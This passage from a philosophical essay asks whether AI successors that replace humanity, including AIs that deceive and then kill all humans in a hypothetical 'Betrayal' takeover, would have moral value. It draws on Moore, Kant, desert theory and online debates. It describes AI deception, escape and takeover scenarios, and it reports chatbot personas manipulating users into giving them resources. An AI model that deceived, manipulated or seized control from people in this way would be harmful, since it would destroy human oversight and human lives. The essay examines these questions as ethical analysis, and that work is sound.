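The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers an account of why people care about humanity's future that doesn't start from the welfare of future people, so it might help justify giving these AI successors zero value. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live a full life but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many of their activities would then seem less worthwhile to them. A cancer researcher whose results lie decades away would have little reason to go on, and even pleasures that seem unrelated to posterity might become less appealing.

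Scheffler adds the infertility scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* and expects that people would despair there too, even though nobody's life is cut short. He concludes that the existence of people not yet born matters to us more, in some respects, than our own survival. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he develops this into several reasons to want humanity to last, including love of humanity and the wish for the things we value to continue.

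This explains well why a person might be horrified by Betrayal even after hearing how happy the successors will be. She loves humanity, and nothing that happens to other beings makes up for losing what she loves. The account less clearly justifies giving the successors zero value. The cancer researcher's work would be pointless in a world without human bodies, but a mathematician might be comforted to learn that somebody would go on proving theorems. If she wants the things she values to continue, successors who kept them going would partly satisfy that wish. Successors who cared about nothing that humans care about, as in Christiano's picture of an automated PepsiCo, would not satisfy it at all. So an appeal to Scheffler supports giving some successors a value near zero and others a value well above it.

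His account also concerns what the future does for people alive now. It explains why a person wants humanity to last, but leaves open whether the successors' good gives her any reason to care.

### Who counts as one of us

The discussion so far has treated "humanity" as the object of loyalty without saying much about what it is. Barnett finds it confusing that people attach so much importance to the species as an abstract concept when they could be partial to actual individuals. He distinguishes everyone now alive from humanity over time, which includes all the humans who could ever exist. He relies on this distinction when he compares replacement by AIs to the succession of human generations, because in both cases everyone now alive eventually dies.

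A person may also be loyal to human values, meaning the things people care about, whoever carries them on. The three loyalties cover different beings.

| Loyalty to | Distant human descendants | AIs that share human values | AIs that share none |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Not covered, except through what living people want for them | Not covered, with the same exception | Not covered, with the same exception |
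| The human species | Covered while they remain human | Not covered | Not covered |
| Human values | Covered if they keep those values | Covered | Not covered |

Loyalty to people now alive is the easiest to justify, because they are real individuals with a great deal to lose. It gives a person strong reason to prevent Betrayal, but no particular reason to prefer human descendants to successors, or Empty to Betrayal, unless the living want that.

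Loyalty to the species can exclude AIs entirely, but people seldom hold to it when they think about the very long term. Panickssery accepts that her descendants may change beyond recognition, provided that each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She would consider editing her own genes one at a time until she had become her own distant descendant, if she could reflect on each step. She might also accept a simulation in which her family and its descendants evolved very quickly, as long as the simulated people really were the same people and lived full lives. In these cases, she seems to care about unbroken and willing descent.

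Betrayal fails that test because nobody in the present generation endorses it. Gift might pass, since people hand over willingly and could regard the AIs as heirs. One reader told Panickssery that anyone content to be replaced by their grandchildren is a successionist in a sense, and that the rest is "merely talking price". Another objected that, by the same reasoning, anyone willing to treat evil people badly would be in favour of bad things. When pressed on what "my kind" meant, the second reader gave as central examples those he loves and who love him, his friends, and people who share a certain enlightenment morality. An AI could belong to that group, though a human who murdered his friends could not, and presumably neither could an AI that did so.

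One of Barnett's critics argued that people can't mainly be attached to the species, because many who worry about AI expect a future full of emulated humans, which are minds copied from human brains and run on computers. Such a future wouldn't continue humanity's genes. Barnett replied that these people still draw the line at species, in a slightly wider sense that includes faithful copies of evolved beings. He may be right about some of them. But a person who would welcome both a copy of a human mind and an AI that thought and felt in much the same way isn't drawing the line by genes or ancestry.

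Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whether "us" could include some AIs. He assumes that "we" and "humanity" refer to the same beings, and that people care about humanity's survival partly because it is their own. The answer then depends on what kind of thing each of us is. According to animalism, each of us is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which is why many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would go with it.

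Animalism excludes AIs from humanity, however much they resemble us. It may also exclude our remote descendants. Sauchelli imagines that a damaged environment turns them into a new species that can still speak some of our languages and enjoy most of our culture. It would be strange to say that humanity had then gone extinct in any sense worth regretting. He notes that Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who works on existential risk, doesn't think such a change is concerning in itself. Toby Ord, another philosopher in the field, extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

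Like Bostrom's definition, Ord's could cover the successors in Betrayal. Sauchelli therefore sees a challenge for people who write about AI risk, who need an idea of "us" that includes evolved descendants but excludes dangerous AIs. Requiring both biological ancestry and a similar mind could achieve this, but the ancestry requirement needs a reason, because it would exclude an AI with a perfectly human mind while admitting a descendant whose mind was barely similar enough.

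The psychological approach creates a different difficulty for someone who wants to dismiss the successors. If some AIs have the right kind of mind to be one of us, then Betrayal is a crime committed by members of our own group, and that person can no longer dismiss the successors as outsiders. They would have to dismiss them because of the treachery, as people sometimes disown relatives who commit terrible crimes.

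### Is zero a preference or a mistake?

Commenters on Barnett's 2025 post repeatedly turned from AI to the nature of value. One critic suspected that Barnett was assuming a deep moral truth that any intelligent being was as likely as a human to discover. The critic rejected that assumption, saying that he valued what he chose to value, that this was obviously related to human values, and that an entity picked at random was unlikely to do better by that standard.

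Barnett replied that he doesn't accept moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. The critic pointed out that utilitarians also give some things no weight, such as rocks and plants. Barnett answered that rocks and plants have no well-being or preferences, but he granted that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view.

After that concession, Barnett could say that his critic wasn't an impartial utilitarian, but not that the critic was mistaken. The two ended up broadly agreeing. Barnett explained that his post was about what a common moral theory implies, and the critic had never claimed to hold that theory.

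If there are no moral facts, the remaining question is whether a person would still give these AI successors zero value after careful thought. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* uses roughly this standard. The commenter cares about which preferences they would endorse on reflection, and thinks there is a moderate case for expecting other people who reflect to reach similar ones. They give less weight to preferences that vary among thoughtful people. The zero-value view does badly on this last criterion, since Williams and Singer were both thoughtful and reached very different conclusions about the aliens. Someone who shares the commenter's outlook should therefore hold the view fairly tentatively, even if she still endorses it on reflection.

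It may also be hard to predict what a person would value after reflection. One of Panickssery's readers reports that he changed so much between 2010 and 2025 that his earlier self would have been horrified. He resisted the changes for months but now fully endorses them, and he expects to change again in ways that would horrify him today. A woman who gives the successors zero value today might work beside AIs for ten years, come to love some of them, and decide that she had been callous. Another reader thinks it plausible that most people would endorse some kind of successionism after reflection.

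But not every change of mind results from reflection. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and few people would want that chatbot to run the future. The woman who changes her mind after ten years may have learned something about AIs, or they may have manipulated her. Endorsement on reflection is a useful standard only if she can tell which happened, and she has some reason to trust her present judgement over one shaped by a manipulative machine.

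If there are moral facts, giving the successors zero value could survive everything above and still be wrong. A realist who thinks, like Savulescu, that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it has to say that the last human in the pain case should press the key for the successors' sake. He would naturally add that anyone's happiness counts for something too. But realism alone doesn't make partiality a mistake. As Grau observes about reasons in general, the facts might include special reasons for humans to care about humanity. Realists who believe that parents owe more to their own children already accept facts of this kind. Such facts would make it correct for a human to care less about the successors. Caring nothing would be correct only if it were also a fact that their welfare gives a human no reason at all, and the example of parents and children doesn't support that.

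### Where the attitudes come from

Each side has tried to weaken the other's position by explaining why people hold it. Opponents of partiality argue that evolution would have produced it whether or not humans deserve any preference, because ancestors who favoured their relatives left more descendants. On this view, feeling partial is no evidence that our relatives or our species matter more.

This argument is a serious problem for someone who claims that humans have greater value whoever is judging. It is a weak objection to someone who says only that she cares more about humans. A man who learns why evolution made him love his daughter doesn't usually love her less. Panickssery says that her own preference is hardwired by biology and doesn't see that as a problem.

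The evolutionary explanation also fits loyalty to family better than loyalty to the species. For most of their history, humans competed mainly with other humans, so loyalty to all of humanity would have brought little advantage. Loyalty probably spread from the family to the species in large part through culture, and if so, its origins don't show that it must stop there.

Impartial concern may be open to the same kind of explanation. Sympathy evolved, and so did our conviction that pain is bad. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, in their book on Sidgwick, argue that impartial benevolence is an exception. Evolution would not favour caring equally about strangers, so they think reason must have led people to it. That may protect the idea that everyone's good counts equally, but a utilitarian also needs a view about what is good. If she says it is pleasure and the absence of pain, her view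 has an obvious evolutionary explanation.

One of Panickssery's readers tries to draw moral conclusions directly from evolution, and arrives at zero. He thinks suffering is bad because it closely tracks damage to the well-being and fitness of an evolved creature. He concludes that a thing that is neither alive nor subject to evolution is not a moral patient, except where treating it as one benefits humans, as with pets, and that a world containing only AIs therefore has no utilitarian value. Unlike most arguments for zero, this one yields exactly zero, but it would apply to Gift as much as to Betrayal. It may also fail over the long run, because AIs that copied themselves with small variations and competed for resources would be subject to natural selection, and by his test they might become moral patients.

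Kulveit explains why successionism would spread, setting aside whether it is true. People who build advanced AI mostly know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they want to think of themselves as good. Many are sad that machines will make human achievements obsolete, dread catastrophe, and fear ending up on the wrong side of history. They have also grown up believing that technology makes life better. An ideology that treats AI successors as our worthy children relieves all this discomfort at once and lets the builders see themselves as heroes.

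He finds that the underlying ideas are already circulating. Some people dwell on human cruelty, so that losing humanity seems less sad. Others compare defending humanity to racism, or treat the rise of machines as historically inevitable. AIs can spread such ideas too. A chatbot persona that persuades users it is conscious and deserves their help may get more resources from them, although developers have commercial reasons to train their systems to appear harmless.

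The account plausibly describes some people in AI companies. The researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in machines fits that description, and her readers might reasonably give his opinion less weight for that reason. The account is much less plausible as an explanation of the arguments. Sidgwick and Singer, who developed the main premises, weren't building AI and had no guilt about it to relieve. Kulveit believes that successionism is false and argues briefly against it in an appendix, but his explanation of how it spreads isn't one of those arguments.

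One commenter objected that Kulveit was psychologising his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about concern for AI safety. Another strongly disagreed, calling the analysis brilliant and saying that people in the industry who openly want to replace humanity are a danger to humanity. Kulveit admitted he had overlapping worries about the spread of ideas of doom, and said he had notes on the subject.

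In the appendix he also distinguishes the claim that some form of succession might happen and even be desirable from the claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Successionists tend to conflate the two. He objects to the second claim but allows that a wiser future humanity might choose to hand over to AI, so his objection doesn't commit him to giving every AI successor zero value.

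Kulveit advises being suspicious of any neat solution to the discomfort of AI that makes you the hero. People who oppose AI takeover could apply this advice to the view that AI successors have zero value if they came about by betraying humanity. It is uncomfortable to fight to prevent a future that might contain an enormous amount of happiness, and it would be a relief to learn that the happiness counts for nothing. Soldiers have often found it easier to fight when they believed something similar about the enemy.

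## Whether a betrayal lowers the value of what it produces

Loyalty to humanity counts equally against the successors in Gift and those in Betrayal, since none of them are human. The successors in the two futures are also exact duplicates, so a person who values Gift highly and gives Betrayal no value must be basing that difference on the futures' histories.

Living people lose years of life in Betrayal but not in Gift. To set that loss aside, we can imagine another future, Plague, in which a natural disease kills everyone on the day the AIs would have struck. The AIs did their best to find a cure, and duplicates of the same successors follow. The dead lose exactly as much in Plague as in Betrayal, so anyone who values Plague at 10¹⁷ and Betrayal at zero is attributing the whole difference to the treachery.

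### Subtracting the wrong

The simplest way to count the treachery is to treat it as one more bad thing in the world and subtract it. If the wrong is as bad as losing P good life-years, Betrayal is worth 10¹⁷ − P. That is zero only if P is exactly 10¹⁷. If P is smaller, Betrayal still has some value, and if P is larger, Betrayal is worse than Empty.

Any fixed penalty also matters less as the successors multiply. Suppose the wrong is as bad as losing 10¹⁵ good years, the entire human future in Continued. If ten billion successors are alive at any time, they make up for it in 100,000 years. The total value of the future would then be negative before that date, zero for an instant, and positive afterwards. Hardly anyone who calls Betrayal worthless can mean that its value changes in this way.

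If no amount of happiness could make up for murdering humanity, Betrayal would be terrible rather than worthless, but that wouldn't show that the successors' lives add nothing. Suppose the AIs deceive and kill everyone, then break down because of a fault they overlooked, and nothing follows. The wrong is the same as in Betrayal, so we must subtract the same amount for it from both futures. Betrayal still contains 10¹⁷ good life-years that the other future lacks.

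She could instead let the penalty grow with the number of successors, arguing that profiting greatly from a crime is worse than profiting a little. But if a man murders his uncle for some shares, the murder doesn't become worse when the shares double in price a century later. The successors' happiness makes matters worse only if the combination of massacre and happiness is bad in a way that the massacre alone is not.

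### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore held in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so a combination can be worse than that sum. Philosophers call a whole whose value differs from the sum an organic unity. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces the idea by asking whether a life is only as good as the sum of its days.

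Moore's own example is the awareness of beauty. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value. Awareness doesn't seem to have much value by itself either, since people are aware of dull things all day. Yet awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable, so most of the value must come from the combination. Moore thought that bad things could combine in a similar way, into a whole much worse than the sum of its parts. Someone might likewise find happiness made possible by a massacre hideous, even if she doesn't object to the happiness itself.

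Moore's theory doesn't give her enough support, because he insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *British Ethical Theorists 0014 Values* (2019), explains that the whole has a further value "as a whole", which we add to the values of its parts to find its value "on the whole". The successors' lives in Betrayal therefore keep their full value of 10¹⁷. For the total to be zero, everything bad about the future, including the badness of the combination, must also add up to exactly 10¹⁷.

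The badness of a combination can grow with the number of successors. Setting aside the killing itself, suppose each good life-year that rests on the massacre adds a badness of *k*. Betrayal is then worth 10¹⁷ × (1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.9, Betrayal keeps a tenth of its value. If *k* is 1, Betrayal is worth nothing, however many successors there are. If *k* is 1.1, Betrayal is worth −10¹⁶, and every additional happy successor makes the world worse. A defender of zero would have to explain why *k* is exactly 1. If *k* were slightly higher, she would have a reason to hope that a population of happy beings who had harmed nobody would soon die out.

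The principle of organic unities doesn't imply that a betrayal and the good it produces form a bad whole. Moore thought it possible, though doubtful, that adding something bad to a good whole could improve it. Someone who loves tragedy might say that a civilisation that comes to understand the terrible crime at its origin is better than one with nothing to regret. That claim is repugnant when 8 billion people have died, but the principle alone doesn't rule it out.

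Moore also distinguished a part of a good thing from a cause of it. Taking away a part leaves a different whole, but if the good thing could exist without its cause, taking away the cause leaves its value unchanged. The massacre is a part of the history that starts today, but only one of the causes of a happy century a million years from now. Under Moore's theory, a person can therefore value the whole history less, but has no grounds for valuing the distant century less in Betrayal than in Plague. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* also casts doubt on the principle itself.

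### Happiness that is good only on a condition

A more direct way to reach zero is to say that happiness has value only under a certain condition. If the condition fails, happy years have no value to cancel out, whether there are 10¹⁷ of them or 10³⁰.

Kant held a view of this kind in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*. He thought that only a good will, roughly a firm commitment to doing what is right because it is right, makes a being worthy of happiness. He also thought that an impartial rational spectator could never take pleasure in seeing a being with no trace of a good will enjoy unbroken prosperity.

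*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 2012, first published in 1983) helps explain how this view can be coherent. Korsgaard separates whether we want something as an end or as a means from whether its value comes from itself or from another source. People want happiness as an end, but its value may still come from something outside it. Someone can therefore admit that the successors want happiness for its own sake, but deny that their happiness has any value when the condition for its value isn't met.

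Much then depends on what the condition is. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) describes three ways the value of happiness might depend on a good will. Happiness might help a person of good will do her duty, she might deserve it, or she might give it value by choosing it. Langton thinks desert is Kant's main reason for treating happiness as only conditionally good, while Korsgaard emphasises choice.

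On either reading, the condition concerns the character of those who are happy or who choose happiness. It counts against AIs that planned the massacre and are still pleased with it, but not against an honest successor who comes into existence a thousand years later with as good a will as anyone in Gift. Korsgaard's reading also makes it harder for a human to dismiss the successors. If I think my own choices can make things good, I must grant the same power, and the same worth, to others who choose rationally, so I can hardly deny them to an equally rational AI.

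Kant also held that rational nature has unconditional worth, so on his view the betrayers would still have worth even if their happiness had none.

If something has value only under a condition, its value is exactly zero when the condition isn't met, with no automatic risk of being negative. The desert reading could make it negative because, as Langton puts it, a world where the wicked prosper is worse than one where they languish, which suggests that their happiness is bad, not just worthless.

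A person would need a different condition to give every successor in Betrayal zero value, such as that happiness is good only if it did not require a great wrong. Betrayal would then be worth nothing and Plague would be worth 10¹⁷, whatever the successors are like. The person would also have to reject the utilitarian premise that a being's origin does not affect the value of its welfare.

### Value that depends on history

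Such a condition seems to conflict with the traditional view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, which implies that exact duplicates must have the same value. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that we should leave open the possibility that intrinsic value also depends on how a thing is related to other things, including how useful it is. One of his examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. We might reasonably value that pen for its own sake because of this past use, and an identical pen from the same box would not have this value.

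Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2005), in *A Distinction in Value*, also argue that things and persons can have value for their own sake because of their relations to other things. By the same reasoning, such relations should also be able to lower a thing's value. A family might want nothing more to do with a beautiful bowl after learning that their grandfather took it from the house of a murdered neighbour, though they would happily eat from an identical one.

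So the successors being duplicates does not prove that Gift and Betrayal are equally valuable. This removes an obstacle to giving Betrayal zero value, but it does not establish that value, because the examples don't show how much value a bad history takes away. A bad history could make a future's value negative as easily as zero.

Unlike successors, pens and bowls have no welfare, so the bowl loses nothing when the family puts it away in a cupboard. A successor's happiness matters to the successor, whatever anyone else thinks of its history. The pen's history also gives it value in addition to its ordinary usefulness, and the stolen bowl still holds soup despite its history. By analogy, a shameful origin might make the successors' civilisation less admirable without making its inhabitants' lives less worth living.

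A successor living 100,000 years from now might open a sealed archive to learn whether humanity died in Plague or in Betrayal. If happiness that required a great wrong has no value, she could learn from the archive that her children's happiness is worthless, along with everything else anyone in her civilisation has ever enjoyed. She might well feel horror and shame at what she read, but it is hard to believe that she should also stop thinking it matters whether her children are happy.

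### What the successors deserve

History can also affect value through desert. In *Adjusting utility for justice*, an essay from 1995, Feldman (2012) tries to answer what he regards as the most profound moral objection to act utilitarianism, that it ignores justice. In a well-known example from W. D. Ross, we can give either 10 units of good to a virtuous person or 50 to a wicked one, and a utilitarian must give the 50 to the wicked one. Feldman still adds up welfare, but he adjusts the value of each person's welfare according to what she deserves.

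In *Comparative and non-comparative aspects of desert-adjusted axiologies*, Belardinelli (2020) uses Feldman's graphs to calculate what 10 units of pleasure are worth when different people receive them.

| What the person deserves | Value of her 10 units of pleasure |
|---|---|
| 10 units of pleasure | 20 |
| Neither pleasure nor pain | 10 |
| 10 units of pain | 0 on one version, less than 0 on another |

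On this theory, a villain's happiness can be worth exactly nothing without any coincidence. It can also be worse than nothing, a change Feldman calls the "transvaluation" of pleasure. In a passage quoted in Arrhenius's *Desert as Fit*, Hurka objects that this treats undeserved pleasure as purely evil. He would say that the pleasure is still good, but that a person's having it when she doesn't deserve it is separately bad.

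In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), Kagan represents this separate value as a mountain. As Hurka (2014) explains in a review, the peak is at the amount of happiness a person deserves, and the value falls if she gets more or less. On this version, as on Moore's, the total is zero only when two independent amounts happen to cancel out.

Desert makes little difference to the value of Betrayal as a whole if most of the successors are innocent. The value of the successors' lives falls by 0.001 per cent if the billion betrayers' 10¹² life-years count for nothing, and by 0.002 per cent if those years count as equally bad instead of good. The victims' undeserved loss makes an even smaller difference. According to Arrhenius, Feldman gives a value of −49 to the life of someone who deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets only one. At about the same rate, the 3.2 × 10¹¹ years that the victims deserved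 and never had would subtract roughly another 1.6 × 10¹¹ life-years' worth of value.

The result could be very different if the betrayers filled the universe with copies of themselves. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* bases desert on a person's autonomous choices, the values she adopts through them, and what she does. It compares two equally vicious criminals. One orders the killing of an innocent person by phone. The other wants to do the same but doesn't call, because he suspects that the FBI is tapping his phone. The caller deserves a punishment that the other does not. An AI copied the day after the massacre is like the second criminal, unless we regard it as the same individual as the original, because it has a murderer's character but hasn't murdered anyone. If such copies lived all 10¹⁷ life-years and never changed, their character alone might bring the value of Betrayal down to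 zero or below.

Feldman uses "desert" broadly enough that innocent successors might also deserve something bad. As Belardinelli explains, Feldman lets desert depend on things a person isn't responsible for, including her needs, her luck, her legitimate claims and how much happiness she has already had. An opponent could say that the successors in Betrayal have no legitimate claim to the world they enjoy, but having no claim to something good doesn't make a being deserve something bad. On this point, such a being belongs in the middle row of the table, where pleasure keeps its full value. Having already had a lot of happiness could lower the successors' desert further, but it would lower their duplicates' desert in Gift equally, since they have had just as much.

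Hurka believes that desert is also comparative, so it is bad if equally deserving people fare unequally. The victims of Betrayal deserved as much as the successors and got far less, which might give us another reason to value the future less. The paper that gives the criminals example rejects comparative desert, using the case of two saints who each deserve 20 units of well-being. Sebastian gets 8 and Thomas gets 4. On the comparative view, lowering Sebastian to 4 would make things better in one respect, though it would help nobody. The view also implies that making the successors miserable would be better in one respect, because it would reduce the gap between them and the people who died.

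More generally, Arrhenius (2003) concludes in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics* that Feldman's theory has counter-intuitive implications and is unconvincing when applied to futures with different populations.

### Children of rape and descendants of conquerors

The condition that happiness counts only if it did not require a great wrong would give every successor in Betrayal zero value, but it fails badly when we apply it to human beings. A child whose father raped her mother would never have existed without the crime, so all of her happiness required it. Nobody decent thinks her happiness is worth less than another child's, or that a doctor should try less hard to save her.

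The child's happiness would matter as much as anyone's even if the mother died in childbirth and the father went unpunished and was proud of what he did. This answers a defender who says that the case is different because the mother is alive and may come to love her child.

The descendants of conquerors resemble the successors more closely, because they both owe their existence to a crime and profit from it. Almost everyone alive today must have conquerors among their ancestors. If a great wrong in the past made later happiness worthless, our own lives would have no value, and neither would the 10¹⁵ life-years in Continued.

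Even if we limit the condition to crimes that leave no survivors, it has an absurd implication. Suppose invaders killed everyone on an island 500 years ago and settled there, while other settlers found the neighbouring island empty. Two fishermen, one from each island, live equally happy lives today. The condition would imply that only one of those lives has value, because the fishermen differ in much the same way as the later successors in Betrayal and Plague.

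Perhaps the effect of the wrong fades with time, so that successors created long after the takeover count fully. Suppose the first generation's happiness counts for nothing, the second's for half, the third's for three-quarters, and so on. If there are a million generations with 10¹¹ good life-years each, the total loss is two generations' worth, or 2 × 10¹¹ life-years out of 10¹⁷. An effect that fades this quickly hardly changes the value of Betrayal. But if the effect never faded, we would reach the wrong conclusion about the fishermen.

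### Whether guilt can pass to those who took no part

Blame depends on what a being has chosen or done, and no one chooses their origins, so guilt can't pass from parents to children, though people sometimes speak as if it could. On the theory in *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, too, only a morally responsible being can deserve good or ill, and what she deserves depends most fundamentally on her own autonomous choices.

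People can inherit obligations without inheriting guilt. Germans born long after 1945 pay taxes that help fund compensation for Holocaust survivors, and someone can think this is right without thinking that a young taxpayer is guilty of murder. The obligation belongs to the state, and citizens share the cost of meeting it. The successors might likewise owe something if the institutions that carried out the betrayal still governed them. They could also become guilty of new wrongs, for example by hiding the evidence or celebrating the massacre.

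If human developers were the betrayers, the AIs might be innocent from the beginning. Suppose a thousand developers survive and each lives 10,000 good years. Their lives make up 10⁷ life-years, one part in ten billion of the total, so giving those years zero value would make no noticeable difference. If guilt passed between members of a group, the developers' guilt would pass to the rest of humanity at least as readily as to the AIs. The victims would then share the guilt for their own murder, which is a good reason to reject the idea that guilt spreads this way.

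AIs that knowingly helped the developers are harder to judge. In the theory above, a person is less autonomous if her desires have been shaped by an "alien influence", something outside her normal thinking that she would want to correct for if she knew about it. If developers secretly trained an AI to obey them, and it would reject that training if it understood what they had done, it would deserve less blame than an AI that thought of the plan itself. This could also reduce the guilt of some AIs that betray their makers, since the makers helped form the values that led to the betrayal.

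### Returning what was stolen

Some of the reluctance to value the successors' happiness may really be about what they own. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received from someone entitled to give it away. He thought holdings that resulted from past injustice should be rectified, using an estimate of what would have happened without it. On this theory, the duplicates' different histories matter a great deal, because the successors in Gift own the world that people gave them, while those in Betrayal hold stolen property.

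The philosopher Daniel Butt has argued that people who innocently benefit from an injustice can owe its victims compensation, even if they never asked for the benefit. A woman who inherits a painting and then discovers that her grandfather stole it should probably return it to the owner's family, but nobody would think her life worth less because she had it. Saying that she should return it even presupposes that she is someone with duties.

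In Betrayal, no victims are left to compensate. The successors could perhaps use stored human DNA to create people again and give them part of the world. If the successors gave up a tenth of their own future to do this, and it restored the 10¹⁵ human life-years in Continued, the future would still contain 9.1 × 10¹⁶ good life-years. The new people would not be the victims, so the successors might owe humanity's restoration to the dead, who wanted humanity to go on.

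Many of us would think a future in which the successors made this sacrifice was better than one in which they laughed at the idea. A person who says that any future founded on betrayal is no better than Empty has to treat the two as equally worthless.

### Declining to celebrate

A person who calls Betrayal worthless may mean only that she refuses to be glad about it. Similarly, a Native American may refuse to celebrate the conquest and still value the lives of the settlers' descendants.

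In *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace casts some doubt on how separate these attitudes can be. He argues that if we affirm our lives without reservation, we are committed to affirming whatever had to happen for us to have them, however terrible. If he is right, a successor who is wholly glad to be alive can't wholeheartedly wish that the massacre had never happened. This is a serious problem for the successor, who may love people who would otherwise never have existed.

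A person alive today has no life among the successors to affirm, so she can think their lives good and still wholeheartedly wish for Continued. She can also think Betrayal better than Empty without being glad of either, just as a doctor can think one disease less bad than another without welcoming either.

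## What a betrayal shows about the successors, and whether to answer it in kind

A murderer's descendants are worth no less than anyone else's. Even if a betrayal likewise takes no value away from the future, it could be evidence that the future will contain little of value. In the four futures, we know that the successors live well because that is stipulated in the example. Someone living through a real takeover would know only that AIs had lied to people and were now killing them, and would have to guess what the AIs would do with the universe afterwards. If AIs that do such things seldom go on to create anything good, that person would have reason to expect little good from these ones.

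How far she should lower her expectations depends partly on how high they started, and people who have thought about this disagree widely.

### How good an AI-run future might be

An unaligned AI is one that isn't trying to do what its makers want. In 2018, Christiano considered whether such AIs might still have goals that are good to satisfy. He guessed that this possibility would recover about 25 per cent of the value humanity would otherwise expect to lose by building them. He added that more thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

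Barnett thinks that not knowing AIs' goals gives us no more reason to expect bad ones than good ones, just as not seeing a die roll gives us no reason to expect a low number. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he complains that people often assume AIs will have alien or random preferences without an extraordinary effort to prevent it. He expects AIs that learn from human writing to share many human moral concepts, even if they want different things. And since few people are utilitarians, AIs wouldn't need to be unusually benevolent to match humans.

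One critic replied that minds very different from ours will, on average, have fewer of the traits that make some humans benevolent. People may become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. AIs might have empathy too, but the critic saw no reason to expect it. This reply weakens the comparison with the die, because we know something about why people care for each other and can ask whether the same causes would apply to AIs.

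Unlike Barnett, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects nearly all value to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, and very little to arise as a by-product of economic activity. Suppose a tenth of the world's resources belong to people who want to do as much good as possible, and the rest belong to people who want status. The status seekers may spend their money on land on Earth or on owning the prettiest stars, leaving the altruists to buy most of the computing power cheaply. A human future could then be very good even though most humans contributed little to its value. For an AI future to be as good, some AIs with resources of their own would have to care about doing good.

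Barnett objected that happiness counts the same whatever the motive behind it, so an AI that makes itself intensely happy adds as much value as one that makes someone else equally happy. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to create others, so their total happiness would be tiny compared with that of the populations altruists could create. He also warned that two civilisations could both try to create good experiences but disagree about which are best. By his standards, one might easily get a hundred times less value than the other from the same resources. A hundredfold reduction would bring Betrayal down to 10¹⁵ good life-years, about level with Continued.

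Overall, Greenblatt thought human control was perhaps four times as valuable as AI control. One of his reasons was that companies will train AIs for narrow commercial purposes, which could leave them with strange values. He admitted that his list of reasons wasn't very strong, and thought people could remove some of them fairly easily by training AIs specifically to be good successors.

Barnett suspects that partiality towards humanity explains much of this pessimism. Greenblatt denies it and compares three societies. The first consists of humans very similar to us. The second consists of humans like us in almost every way, except that a gene, which all their descendants will inherit, makes them ultimately care only about the number of paperclips. The third consists of aliens who are extremely different from us but have something like our concepts of happiness, pain and altruism, and are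 about as altruistic as we are. Greenblatt is almost equally happy with the first and the third, and quite unhappy with the second. He would prefer the aliens if they were considerably more altruistic than humans. His answers support his claim that he is judging AIs by what they would care about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are much more pessimistic. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, they say they care about minds of every kind and would like humanity to build superintelligent AI one day. But they expect that an AI built in a rush would leave the galaxies "empty and lifeless places". It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They think most possible minds don't value having a variety of other minds, so such an AI would take all the resources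 it could reach and keep other civilisations from using them.

Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer is reassured that an AI's values will be complex. The AI escapes, kills everyone, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which vaguely human shapes dance and speak. The shows are complex, since no two utterances are alike, but nobody is watching them. The AI never felt anything and has long since had itself taken apart. The parable is a good argument against the view that complexity is enough to make a future valuable, but it doesn't show how likely such a future is.

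A betrayal is a reason to doubt that the AI successors started from human values, and therefore that careful reflection would lead them to better values. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if nothing is objectively valuable, philosophically reflective AIs will produce "an upgraded version of human values". This seems plausible for AIs that start from human values and want to improve them.

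An AI-run future could also be worse than Empty. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that an AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker minds that felt pain, if pain made them work better. Others worried that an expanding AI could take stars that alien civilisations would otherwise have used, in which case a human extinction that left no AIs behind might be better for those civilisations.

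### Whether AIs could have welfare

All these estimates depend on whether anyone in the future would benefit. Barnett expects AIs to be conscious. He points out that octopuses are widely thought to be conscious although their brains evolved separately from ours, and that leading theories define consciousness by how a system processes information, which an AI could copy. One critic was less confident, because pleasure and pain help a person learn while she acts, but the usual training method adjusts an AI's network from outside, and the AI never receives the reward as something it might feel.

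Research published in 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, use scientific theories of consciousness to work out what to look for in a machine. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information when it broadcasts it to many specialised parts of itself, so researchers can check whether an AI has a similar arrangement. Finding one raises the probability that the AI is conscious without proving it.

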